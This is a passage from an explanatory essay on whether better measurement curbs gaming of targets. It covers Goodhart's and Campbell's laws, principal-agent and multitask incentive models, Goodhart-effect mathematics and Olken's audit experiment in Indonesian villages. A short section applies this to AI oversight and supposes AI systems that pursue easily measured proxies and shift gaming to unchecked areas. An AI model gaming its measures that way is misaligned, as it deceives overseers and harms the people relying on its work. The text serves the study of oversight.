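# Does better measurement stop institutions from gaming their targets? The evidence, and what it implies for overseeing AI

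## Proxies, targets and three ways to improve a measure

Much of what people want from public services and companies cannot be measured directly, including how much a school's pupils have learned, how well a hospital cares for its patients, and whether a firm will still be sound in ten years. Governments, boards and investors therefore rely on proxies such as test scores, death rates and quarterly earnings. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. It becomes a *target* once someone attaches pay, funding, a ranking or a punishment to it.

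People who work under a target often engage in *gaming*, which here means any action that raises the measured number more than it serves the goal behind it. The usual response is to repair the measure with a better test, an audit or a longer list of things to count. People have long disagreed about whether such repairs stop the gaming or only move it to whatever remains uncounted. The most famous statements in this dispute come from three people who had rather different problems in mind.

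### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that any regularity economists find in their statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976 and credits one of Goodhart's two contributions with the first mention of "Goodhart's Law".

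The regularity he had in mind linked the quantity of money in an economy to total spending, and so to inflation. If the two move together, a central bank can hope to restrain prices by limiting the money supply. Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the Sydney paper, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, adds that central banks had targeted the measures of money whose relationships had been steadiest, and that those relationships broke down worst.

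The dates fit that story only loosely. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, Hotson (2010), an economist who worked at the Bank in those years, places the first published targets in West Germany in late 1974 and the first British ones in July 1976, a year after Sydney. He recalls that the Bank's economists then set out to build a better model of broad money, the wide definition that includes most bank deposits, with what he calls "a touching faith" in improved statistical technique. Deregulation in the early 1980s upset the model's forecasts. This is an early case in which better technique failed to make a target work, though the evidence is not clean because the rules of banking changed at the same time.

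Goodhart's remark can hold even if nobody cheats and the original regularity was real. Steele (1999) explained in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a real regularity can still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. If one class of deposit comes under pressure, banks will devise another asset that does the same job.

Donald Campbell was an American social psychologist who worked on the evaluation of government programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted this as two laws, and the distinction is useful because the indicator can become inaccurate, the work it measures can get worse, or both can happen.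 Both happened in his police example. Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, officers made the figure inaccurate by leaving complaints off the books until they had solved them. The practice of justice also suffered, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed, some that he had not committed. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal".

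The version most people quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities, and the sentence itself concerned examination results. She adapted it from Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

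Under Campbell's law, the more an indicator is used, the more it is corrupted. In Strathern's version, a measure simply stops being good once it becomes a target. Taken literally, this means that no target could be a good measure, however well designed, which would settle the question of better measurement before anyone looked at the evidence. Campbell's wording leaves open how much corruption a given use causes, and whether a sturdier indicator would be corrupted less.

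### A school with a bonus for reading

A hypothetical school has 100 pupils in the year group that takes the district's reading test, which has 100 one-mark questions. Last year's average score was 60. The district pays the school a bonus for each mark by which this year's average exceeds 60, and this year's average is 64.

Perhaps the school hired a good teacher and bought books for the pupils to take home, and their reading improved enough to earn four more marks. In that case, the target has worked as the district hoped.

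The staff might instead have stayed behind after the test and corrected an average of four wrong answers per script. This is *falsification*, which means changing the report or the reading without changing the thing measured. It can also happen at the start of the year. Campbell passed on rumours from American remedial education that schools gave the first test in a way designed to lower scores, so that the gain by the second test would look larger.

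Or the school found reasons to keep its ten weakest readers at home on test day. If those ten would have averaged 24, the remaining ninety average 64, even though no child has learned more. Raising a score by choosing whom to serve or count is *selection*. Campbell gives an example from employment offices. When managers rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, a practice known as creaming.

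The last possibility is the hardest to condemn, because the teachers worked hard and nobody lied. They cancelled science on Thursdays, stopped reading whole novels aloud, and drilled the class on short passages with multiple-choice questions like those in the test. This is *effort diversion*, which means shifting real work from unrewarded tasks to rewarded ones. Some of it may even help children to read. It counts as gaming to the extent that the score rises more than the pupils' education improves.

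Real cases do not always fit one category. In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, schools hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and agreed to pay them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions that would appear in the final test. This could count as effort diversion, because they did teach, but it is close to falsification, because the teaching had little to do with the pupils' general attainment. The contractors argued in their defence that both sides had defined the goal as a higher score on that one test. Campbell reported that most people found the practice scandalous, but that they still debated whether it was proper to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests.

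### Precision, verification and breadth

Suppose the district now decides to improve its measure. "Better" could mean several things, and they do not bear on the same behaviour.

One is *precision*, or less random error. The district could lengthen the test or average two sittings, so that a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess counts for less. Campbell distinguished variable error, which averages out over many readings, from constant error, which does not. Greater precision reduces only variable error. This helps because a proxy can mislead even when nobody games it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four ways in which proxies fail, and only the one they call adversarial involves people who set out to game the measure. Another, the "regressional" failure, comes from the imperfect match between proxy and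 goal. If fifty schools sit a noisy test and the district rewards the top one, it partly rewards luck. A longer test reduces that problem, but it does nothing about altered scripts, missing pupils or cancelled science lessons, which all push the average in one direction and would distort a very precise test just as much.

*Verification* makes the measure harder to falsify. For example, outside invigilators can hand out the papers, seal them and send them away for marking. This directly targets the staff who stayed behind to alter answers. It only partly addresses selection, because an inspector can check whether an absent child was really ill but can do little about a school that quietly discourages weak readers from enrolling. Even an honest invigilator would find nothing wrong with a test taken by children whose teachers had drilled them for months.

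How well checking works depends largely on who does it. An outside evaluator uncovered the Texarkana coaching, and the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later experiment with teaching by contract. Officials who set a target are less reliable inspectors. *Goodhart's law* points out that authorities often want to show success, and may hold back when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the result. A district superintendent who has promised rising scores, for example, is in this position.

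*Breadth* means covering more of the goal. The district could add science, writing and the reading of longer texts, and could count every pupil on the roll, with a zero for anyone absent without good cause. Schools would then gain less from effort diversion, because fewer valuable tasks would go unrewarded, and less from keeping weak readers at home. Replacing one narrow measure with another does not add breadth. In Campbell's retelling of the literature, a Soviet nail factory with a target in tonnes made the largest nails it could, and one with a target in number of items made the smallest. Campbell expected that several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, but noted that V. F. Ridgway, who had written on performance measures twenty years earlier, doubted it.

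The district could also keep the same test but give it every month instead of every year. This is separate from the three improvements, although people often treat more reporting as better reporting. Averaging many results reduces random error, but a teacher with a test four weeks away has a reason to prefer lessons that raise scores by then. The Cambridge scientist McIntyre (2000) likened Goodhart's law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, arguing that a more precise measurement over a shorter timescale disturbs a system more. The analogy is not evidence about schools, but it raises the possibility that a more precise or more frequent measure could make matters worse.

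*Incentive strength* is how much reward or punishment depends on each unit of a measure. It can change while the measure stays the same, since one test can be used to award a bonus of ten dollars a mark or to decide whether a school closes. Campbell best illustrates its effect by comparing votes and census returns in Chicago. Elaborate precautions protected the honesty of the vote and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought they were right to. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. If that explains the difference, strong incentives can defeat a good deal of verification. How far extra pressure on a proxy goes from useless to harmful is partly a mathematical question. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024)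 argue that it depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur.

### Three hypotheses and a way to separate them

The optimistic hypothesis is that better measurement stops gaming. If the dishonest and wasteful ways to get a high score no longer worked, people would turn to the only way left, which is to do the job well.

The opposing hypothesis is that better measurement only displaces gaming. *Displacement* occurs when gaming moves from a behaviour that has become measured to one that is still unmeasured, as when a school that can no longer alter scripts starts to exclude pupils. Campbell's example comes from the Vietnam War. The American military, embarrassed by inflated estimates of enemy dead, replaced them with a count of bodies left on the battlefield, which was lower and easier to verify. Senior officers then judged units by this count, and having bodies to count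 became a goal alongside, or in place of, gaining control of territory. Campbell even blamed this pressure for Lieutenant Calley's part in the massacre at My Lai. This is a single case, however, and he offered no data to separate the effect of the count from everything else about the war.

A third view is that whether better measurement reduces gaming depends on the type of improvement and the strength of the incentives. Broader measures might reduce gaming where more precise ones do not, or verification might work when the stakes are modest but fail when they are high.

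The school's own score cannot show which of these has happened. Suppose the average score tied to pay rises by 8 marks over three years. The district then brings in outside invigilators, the average drops, and the district takes the lower figure as its new starting point. Over the next three years, the average rises by 6 marks. The children could be learning to read, or the teachers could have switched from changing answers to excluding weak pupils from the test.

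An *untargeted measure*, a second measure of the same goal on which nobody's pay or ranking depends, helps. Suppose the district's researchers give a different reading test, on the same scale, to a random sample of all enrolled pupils and never publish results by school. Suppose also that during the years of altered scripts, scores on this second test rose by only 2 marks, compared with 8 on the test tied to pay. The hypotheses predict different results after the invigilators arrive.

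| Hypothesis | Paid test | Untargeted reading test | Outside the paid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better measurement cures gaming | Up 6 | Up about 6 | No rise in exclusions, no loss in science |
| Better measurement only displaces gaming | Up 6 | Still up only about 2, if the new gaming leaves reading unchanged | More exclusions, or weaker science |
| The result depends on the improvement and the stakes | Up 6 | Near 6 in some districts, near 2 in others | Differences that follow the type of improvement and the size of the bonus |

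Cure and displacement are the two ends of a range. If half of a district's old gaming came back in another form, that would still be a gain. Data from one district can't test the conditional hypothesis, because the test requires comparing places that improved their measures in different ways or attached different amounts of money to them.

An untargeted measure also has weaknesses. A second reading test would miss teachers who improved reading by taking time from science, so the check also has to cover what the target leaves out. Pupils may not try very hard on a test that has no consequences for them. Scores on the two tests can diverge without any gaming because the tests cover different material. Both scores can also rise because of something else that happened in those years, so a comparison group matters. If the district started using the second test to reward or punish anyone, Campbell's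 law would apply to that test too, and it would no longer be trustworthy.

### Why the answer bears on AI

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods, usually AI-assisted, for judging AI work that people cannot judge well unaided. For instance, someone who cannot tell whether a long computer program is safe might have a second AI system search it for faults and then examine the faults it reports. This is an attempt at better measurement, meant partly to guard against *outer misalignment*, a mismatch between the objective on which developers train an AI system and what people want. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how optimisation amplifies even slight mismatches.

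If AI systems ran most of the economy, people would rely on such measures for most of what they knew about the work done for them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has warned of AI systems that pursue what is easy to measure at the expense of what is not. Better oversight tools would make that economy safer if better measurement stops gaming. But if it only shifts gaming to things people don't measure, results could be excellent on everything people checked while losses built up elsewhere.

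## What economic theory predicts when measurement improves

Economists analyse targets as a relationship between a *principal*, who wants something done, and an *agent*, who does it largely out of the principal's sight. In the hypothetical school, the district is the principal and the teachers are the agents. The district cannot watch every lesson, so it pays for results, which depend partly on luck. A teacher who dislikes risk will want a higher salary to make up for the chance of an unlucky year. A flat salary removes that risk, but also any financial reason to work harder. Contracts in this literature balance the agent's risk against the incentive to work, and better measurement reduces the extra salary needed to maintain a given incentive.

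### When an extra signal is worth having

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, concluded that a principal gains from adding a second signal to a contract that already depends on the outcome if and only if the signal carries information about the agent's effort beyond what the outcome reveals. The signal y adds no such information to the outcome x exactly when their joint probability density is the product of two factors, one that does not depend on effort and one that does not depend on y.

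He illustrated this with a repairman whose machine can break down because of a part he maintains or a part he never touches. An owner who knows only how long the machine ran has to base his pay on that, which punishes him for failures he could not prevent. If she can find out which part failed, she can pay him more for the same running time when the other part was at fault, and the same effort then costs her less.

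Holmström proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. A noisy signal makes pay more random, but the principal can give it a very small weight. For small weights, the gain in incentives is proportional to the weight, while the cost of the added risk is proportional to its square, so the gain is larger. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists believe Holmström's result is the most robust in their work on hidden effort.

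For the school, this is close to the optimistic hypothesis. A district that writes its contracts optimally cannot be made worse off by a longer test, an invigilator's report or a second subject, because it can always give a useless measure a weight of zero.

Holmström noted two limits to the theorem. It does not show how much a signal is worth, which matters when measurement costs money, and an informative signal may bring no improvement if the principal considers only simple contracts, such as linear ones. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, since the principal can let such an agent bear the full consequences of the work. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, showed that whether a variable belongs in the contract also depends on how severe the control problem is. More precise measurement can even reduce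 effort. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb analysed cases in which lower volatility has this effect. Suppose a teacher needs both hard work and good luck to reach the score that earns a bonus. A more exact test removes the luck, and the teacher may stop trying.

None of these qualifications deals with gaming. The agent in the 1979 model chooses only how hard to work, so he cannot work on the wrong thing.

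### A linear model with two tasks

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) set out to explain why so many employment contracts specify fixed wages. In its model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Pay is linear, meaning a salary plus a constant amount for each unit of measured performance. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) defended linear pay as more than a convenience. A salesperson with a bonus for reaching a monthly target can gain by pushing sales into next month once the target is safe or out of reach. A constant commission removes that gain, so linear pay already prevents one kind of gaming.

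Let a teacher put effort a = (a₁, a₂) into two tasks, say reading and science, at a personal cost of |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The effort advances the district's goal by an amount worth f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. The district sees only a measure, which equals g·a plus random noise with variance σ². It pays a salary plus b for each unit of the measure, so b is the incentive strength. The teacher's aversion to risk is r.

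What the teacher gets, after allowing for risk, is

salary + b(g·a) − |a|²/2 − rb²σ²/2.

One more unit of effort on a task earns the teacher b times that task's weight in g, and costs an amount equal to the effort already spent on it. The teacher adds effort until the two are equal, so a = bg. The weights in the measure therefore determine how the teacher divides effort among the tasks, and the bonus affects only the total.

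The salary passes from one party to the other and cancels out of the total. Substituting a = bg leaves a joint surplus of

b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2 − rb²σ²/2.

This is largest when

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²),

and the surplus is then

(f·g)² / (2(|g|² + rσ²)).

Noise appears only in the denominators. If the test becomes more precise, σ² falls, and the best bonus and the surplus both rise, but g does not change. With no noise at all, the surplus is cos²θ times the best attainable, where θ is the angle between f and g, so a perfectly precise measure can still produce far less than the best surplus if θ is large. Holmström credits the economist George Baker with analyzing this misalignment in papers from 1992 and 2002. The accounting scholars Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) also treated a measure's fit with the goal, which they called congruity, separately from its precision.

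The table applies the formulas to a district that values reading and science equally, so f = (1, 1).

| Test | g | rσ² | Best bonus | Effort on reading and science | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only, noisy | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 |
| Reading only, exact | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Both subjects, noisy | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both subjects, exact | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

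Removing all noise from the reading test doubles the surplus, but only to half of the best attainable. The rest of the gap closes only when the district also measures science. In this example, a noisy test of both subjects does better than an exact test of one, but the ranking reverses if rσ² for the broader test exceeds 2.

The narrow test leaves science neglected, but improving the test does not make the neglect worse. Effort on science is zero in both of the first two rows, because in this version of the model time spent on reading does not make science harder to teach.

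### Falsification and partial displacement

The same formulas cover falsification. Let the first action be teaching and the second be altering scripts after the test. Only teaching has any value, so f = (1, 0), but both raise the score, so g = (1, 1). Suppose there is no noise. The best bonus is then 0.5, the teacher puts 0.5 into each action, and the surplus is 0.25. The district keeps the bonus low because half of the effort it pays for is worthless. If invigilators make altering scripts impossible, g becomes (1, 0), the best bonus rises to 1, and the surplus rises to 0.5, the maximum attainable. Imperfect invigilation that halves what an altered answer adds to the score raises the surplus from 0.25 to 0.4.

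Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. These accounts raised measured performance but brought in only about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and the scandal severely damaged its reputation.

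When falsification is possible, a more precise measure can increase gaming even as it raises the total surplus. Suppose rσ² falls from 2 to 0 while g stays at (1, 1). The best bonus rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so effort on teaching and effort on altering scripts both double from 0.25 to 0.5. The surplus also doubles, from 0.125 to 0.25. Anyone who judged this reform only by the number of cheating incidents would wrongly conclude that it had done harm.

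A third action makes displacement possible. Suppose a teacher can teach, alter scripts or keep weak pupils away from the test. Each action adds equally to the score, but only teaching has value. Without noise, the best bonus is 1/3, and the teacher puts 1/3 into each action. If invigilators then stop teachers from altering scripts, the district can trust the score more, so the best bonus rises to 1/2. The teacher now puts 1/2 into keeping weak pupils away, up from 1/3, which replaces half of the gaming that the invigilators stopped. But teaching grows by the same amount, total gaming falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the surplus rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

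The displacement occurs entirely because the district changed the bonus in response to better checking. If it had left the bonus at 1/3, exclusion would have stayed at 1/3 and the surplus would have risen to 2/9. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers therefore need to find cases where checking changed but rewards did not, or adjust for the change in rewards. This matters when interpreting evidence on verification, such as the audits of Indonesian road projects, and on broader formulas, such as the one that sets payments in Medicare Advantage, the private-insurance branch of the American public health insurance programme for older people.

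### When tasks compete for effort

A bonus can also reduce effort on work that nobody measures. This happens only if the tasks compete, so that spending more time on reading makes each hour of science harder for the teacher. The teacher would also have to teach some science even without a bonus, because otherwise there would be no effort to reduce.

Let the cost be (a₁² + a₂²)/2 + 0.5a₁a₂. The last term makes the tasks compete. Let the teacher also get a personal satisfaction of 0.5 from each unit of either task, and let the district pay b on reading alone. The teacher's best efforts then satisfy

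a₁ + 0.5a₂ = 0.5 + b and a₂ + 0.5a₁ = 0.5.

With no bonus, the teacher chooses 1/3 for each subject. A bonus of 0.5 changes her choice to 1 for reading and 0 for science. She used to teach some science for its own sake and now teaches none, although nobody told her to stop and the reading test may be exact.

Whether this is harmful depends on how much science is worth relative to reading. If the district values a unit of science three times as much as a unit of reading, so that f = (1, 3), the value of the teacher's work falls from 4/3 to 1. If it values them equally, the value rises from 2/3 to 1. Each extra unit of effort on reading takes half a unit away from science, so a bonus of this size does harm only if science is worth more than twice as much as reading.

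The harm also occurs only if the district sets the bonus too high. If f = (1, 3) and the district cannot fine the teacher for teaching reading, the best bonus is zero. A district that understood this would pay a flat salary, however good its reading test was. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain fixed wages in jobs where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

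A district can easily get this wrong if it considers only reading and uses the single-task formula, b = 1/(1 + rσ²), which gives a larger bonus whenever the test becomes more precise. If better testing cuts rσ² from 9 to 1, the district raises the bonus from 0.1 to 0.5, and the value of the teacher's work falls from about 1.27 to 1. Better measurement makes matters worse here only because the district left science out when it set the bonus, and officials who want to report rising scores have a motive to leave it out.

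Holmström concluded that an employer can get more of something that is hard to measure either by paying for it directly, however poor the measure, or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. In the extreme case, where the agent divides a fixed amount of attention between two tasks, the employer has to reward both equally or the agent will drop one. If both tasks are essential and one cannot be measured at all, the best reward for either is zero. The employer can also split the job. One teacher could earn a bonus for preparing pupils for tests while another earned a salary for teaching what the tests leave out, an idea Holmström attributes to the economist Derek Neal.

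He also warned about a popular way to gain precision, comparing agents with each other. If flu gave every school in the district a bad year, ranking the schools removes the effect of the flu from the comparison. By the logic of 1979, this is an improvement. But when people have several tasks, ranking them gives them less reason to help each other, or they may collude to keep everyone's effort down.

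### When more information hurts, and when secrecy helps

The argument that information cannot hurt assumes the principal can ignore it, but a principal may be unable to promise to do so. A district that has a teacher's test results will find it hard to disregard them when deciding on promotions, and the teacher knows this in advance.

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat shows that when agents want to look able, observing their decisions can make those decisions worse. An agent does best to use everything he knows when the principal sees only the consequences of his decision. If the principal can also see the decision itself, the agent may ignore his private knowledge and do what an able person would be expected to do. For example, a teacher with an inspector in the room might give the standard lesson even though she knows that this class needs something else.

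Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik reached a related conclusion in *Muddled Information* (2019), using a model in which people differ both in true quality and in how well they can game the measure. When more depends on the result, skill at gaming accounts for more of the differences between scores, so observers learn less about quality. In a later paper they showed that a decision-maker who could commit to a rule in advance would put less weight on the data than seems right once the data are in. For example, if a university promised to give test scores less weight than they appeared to deserve, gaming would distort the scores less. The promise would be hard to keep because, once the scores were in, each admissions decision would look better if the university gave them full weight.

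Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) asked whether vagueness about the incentive scheme itself could help. In their model, the agent knows which of two tasks is easier for him, and the principal does not. If the principal publishes the scheme, the agent concentrates on the easier task. If he does not know which task will carry the larger reward, he spreads his effort across both to protect himself, but he bears more risk than under a published scheme. Vagueness works best when the principal needs both tasks done and the agent strongly dislikes risk.

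The two-subject school shows why random testing can work. Suppose the district can give only one test, and the test has no noise. Announcing a reading test in advance gives a surplus of 0.5. Suppose instead that the district tosses a coin after the teaching is over, tests whichever subject comes up and pays a bonus of 2 for each unit. On average the teacher earns 1 for each unit of effort on either subject, so she puts 1 unit into each and the surplus rises to 1. She bears no risk, because equal effort earns the same whichever subject is tested. Random testing therefore gives the same benefit as testing both subjects, with half the tests. If the tests are noisy, however, she bears more risk, because a bonus of 2 on one test has twice the variance of a bonus of 1 on each of two tests. Random testing also cannot help with anything the district is unable to measure.

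*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) presents such options as practical choices for people who design measures. Secrecy prevents gaming only until participants guess the measure, which becomes easier as they see who gets rewarded. The managers who run the scheme may also leak the measure if their own superiors judge them by the results. Choosing part of the formula afterwards, such as the weights, lets the designer discount a gamed measure but also allows favouritism. Randomisation makes gaming less profitable, but participants may find it unfair. All three options weaken the link between what people do and what they receive, which was supposed to motivate them.

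Manheim's remaining option, diversification, amounts to greater breadth. He argues that even a crude measure of a neglected subject may be very useful. Several measures help less if they share a weakness. For example, adding tests in new subjects does nothing to prevent cheating if pupils can cheat on all of them, and it takes up more lesson time. A complicated formula also makes it harder for the designer to foresee how people will exploit it.

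Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching an adequate level instead of the highest possible one. This reduces the pressure on the measure, though the limit can itself become a target. He gives the example of airlines, which tried to get as close as they could to the legal maximum on flight crews' working hours.

### Features that the measure leaves out

Agents in the linear model stop adding effort when the extra reward no longer makes up for it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) instead examines what happens if someone optimizes a proxy as far as possible. The paper considers a person who cannot write down everything that matters and so gives an AI system a partial list, but the mathematics applies equally to a school.

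*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, explains and criticises their model. In the model, a state of the world consists of n features, such as reading, science and pupils' happiness. True value depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up limited resources and has a floor below which it cannot go. Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy leaves every omitted feature at its floor. If an omitted feature were above its floor, moving resources from it to a measured feature would raise the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

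Neth's example has two features, x and y, which cannot fall below zero and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is x + y, which is highest when both are about 3.32. Someone who maximises x alone reaches about 4.25 for x and zero for y. That lowers true value from 6 to about 4.25 if they started at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 if they started at (2, 2), despite the loss of y.

With a third feature, broadening the measure can turn a loss into a gain. Suppose x, y and z satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20, again with floors of zero, and each starts at 2, for a total of 6. Maximising x alone lowers the total to about 4.2. Maximising x + y raises it to about 6.5, compared with a maximum of about 8.2. But z falls to zero in both cases, so people who cared mainly about z would see displacement and no improvement.

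The disagreement is over when the loss of omitted features makes things worse overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a condition called compactness, which roughly requires that nobody can trade one feature for another without limit while keeping true value above a given level and costs within budget. When the condition holds, maximising a partial proxy can push true value arbitrarily low, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough.

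Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because real floors may not be low, and in the example that starts at (2, 2) the floor prevents any net loss. He also finds it too strong, because it excludes every scale of value with a lowest possible level, and proxies can fail on those scales too. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is currently above its floor and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

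The conclusion follows almost immediately from this condition, so the hard part is deciding whether the condition holds. For a school, it holds if the best possible reading scores with no science at all would be worse than what the school provides today. Most parents would probably think so. The theorem doesn't show whether a bonus would ever push a school that far. Neth acknowledges that his results concern the long run and don't show how quickly the damage arrives.

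Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repeatedly changing the proxy, so that at each stage it tracks the features that matter most and least at the margin while the others stay constant. Neth replies that this requires someone to measure every feature, and a person who could do that would not need a proxy. He suggests, more modestly, stopping when things start to get worse. But the damage may be slow to appear, and other events may hide it or cause a decline unrelated to the target.

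### Rare but very large errors

Other models leave out how people respond to a target and describe what happens when someone selects the cases with the highest scores. In these models, the measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They track the average of G among cases with M above some threshold m, as m keeps rising. Assuming that error and goal are independent, El-Mhamdi and Hoang argued that the result depends on how often very large errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and distinguished several outcomes.

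There is no Goodhart effect if, as the selection threshold rises, the measure stays correlated with the goal among the cases above it and the average value of the goal approaches its maximum. In the *benign* case, the correlation fades to zero, but the average still approaches the maximum. In the *weak* case, the average stays below some level short of the maximum, however high the threshold. In the *strong* case, the average falls towards the minimum, so selecting on the measure eventually picks out the worst cases.

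When goal and error both follow a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the outcome is benign as long as the goal varies more than the error. If the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent error has a variance of 1, the goal averages about 0.8m among cases that score above a high threshold m. A district that rewarded only its very highest-scoring schools would still reward good schools, but the scores would no longer help it rank those schools against each other.

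The result changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, which means that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high score then most likely reflects an enormous error. Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out a case in which large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, as they would if the worst schools cheated the most. The average goal among top scorers then falls towards zero in proportion to 1/mᵏ. The exponent k is larger when the error's tail is lighter, so within this family of cases the goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. But when errors are independent of the goal and the goal has a light tail, a heavier error tail makes things worse. The effect of making large errors rarer therefore can't be predicted without also knowing where they occur.

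A longer test would leave the few schools with wholly invented scores at the top of the list. If a district rewards only the top schools, auditing the highest scores could help it more than any improvement in average precision.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that developers can never state their goals perfectly and that nobody can know in advance when further optimising a proxy will become harmful. They regard the strong effect as the plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the strong effect is usual. Majka and El-Mhamdi found a benign outcome with normally distributed errors and the strong effect in a specially constructed heavy-tailed case, and they call for empirical work on which kind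 of error real measures have.

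## Randomised experiments that changed the monitoring

Outside an experiment, better checking usually comes with new rewards, new managers or a public scandal, and a lottery can separate its effect from theirs. If a researcher draws lots to decide which villages face an inspector, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how many dishonest officials they have. Any later difference between the groups is then due to either chance or the inspector.

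Randomised experiments provide weaker evidence about long-term or large-scale effects. Most last a year or two, and people may need longer to find a way around a check or to make friends with the inspector. They also test closer scrutiny at a few hundred sites while the rest of the country carries on as before. A national programme would need far more inspectors, and it might change who wants the inspected jobs. Researchers can also detect displacement only where they thought to look.

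### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reported an experiment in 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each village had won a grant, typically about $8,800, and was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money. The team could steal by claiming to have bought more rock than it had, or by billing the project for work that villagers had done for free.

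The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of these projects. After the villages had set their budgets, but before they began to build, 283 of them learned that the agency would definitely audit their projects and that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network that specialises in such trials, notes that many people considered the agency itself corrupt, so more audits might have led to bribes for the auditors instead of less theft.

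Olken's untargeted measure was an independent estimate of what each road had cost. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along each road and calculated how much material the road contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Some sand always blows away during construction, so the team built four short test roads with known quantities of material to find out how much disappears when nobody steals. The villagers did not hear about the engineers' survey until the surveyors arrived, and the audit agency never saw the results.

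Missing spending on the road averaged 27.7 percent in villages without the extra audits and 19.2 percent in audited villages, a fall of 8.5 percentage points, or nearly a third. For the road alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. In one alternative calculation, Olken compared villages only within the groups used for the lottery, and the estimate fell to 4.8 points. When he included the roads' culverts and retaining walls, the estimate was close to 9 points in every calculation.

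The threat of an audit seems to have been enough. Some villages had an audit during construction and another afterwards, while others had only the later audit, which came after the engineers had finished their measurements. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

Even without the extra audits, village teams hardly inflated prices. The missing money all came from overstated quantities. Anyone can check the price of gravel with a supplier, but it is much harder to check how much gravel lies under a finished road, so this is what one would expect if people steal where checking is difficult.

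Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were procedural, such as a missing receipt or a tender that nobody had put in writing. Such findings could embarrass an official but rarely support a prosecution. The audits worked best where embarrassment could hurt the village head in an upcoming election. If the head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimated that only about 6 percent of spending was missing. Higher stakes helped here because they came from the risk of being caught rather than from a reward for a good score.

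### How much of the gain could have gone to relatives

The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but they did not ask who got the jobs. In a household survey, Olken found that audits made relatives of village officials 7.9 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project, compared with other households. For relatives of the project head, the increase was 13.8 points. These are large increases, given that about 30 percent of all households had someone working on the road for pay.

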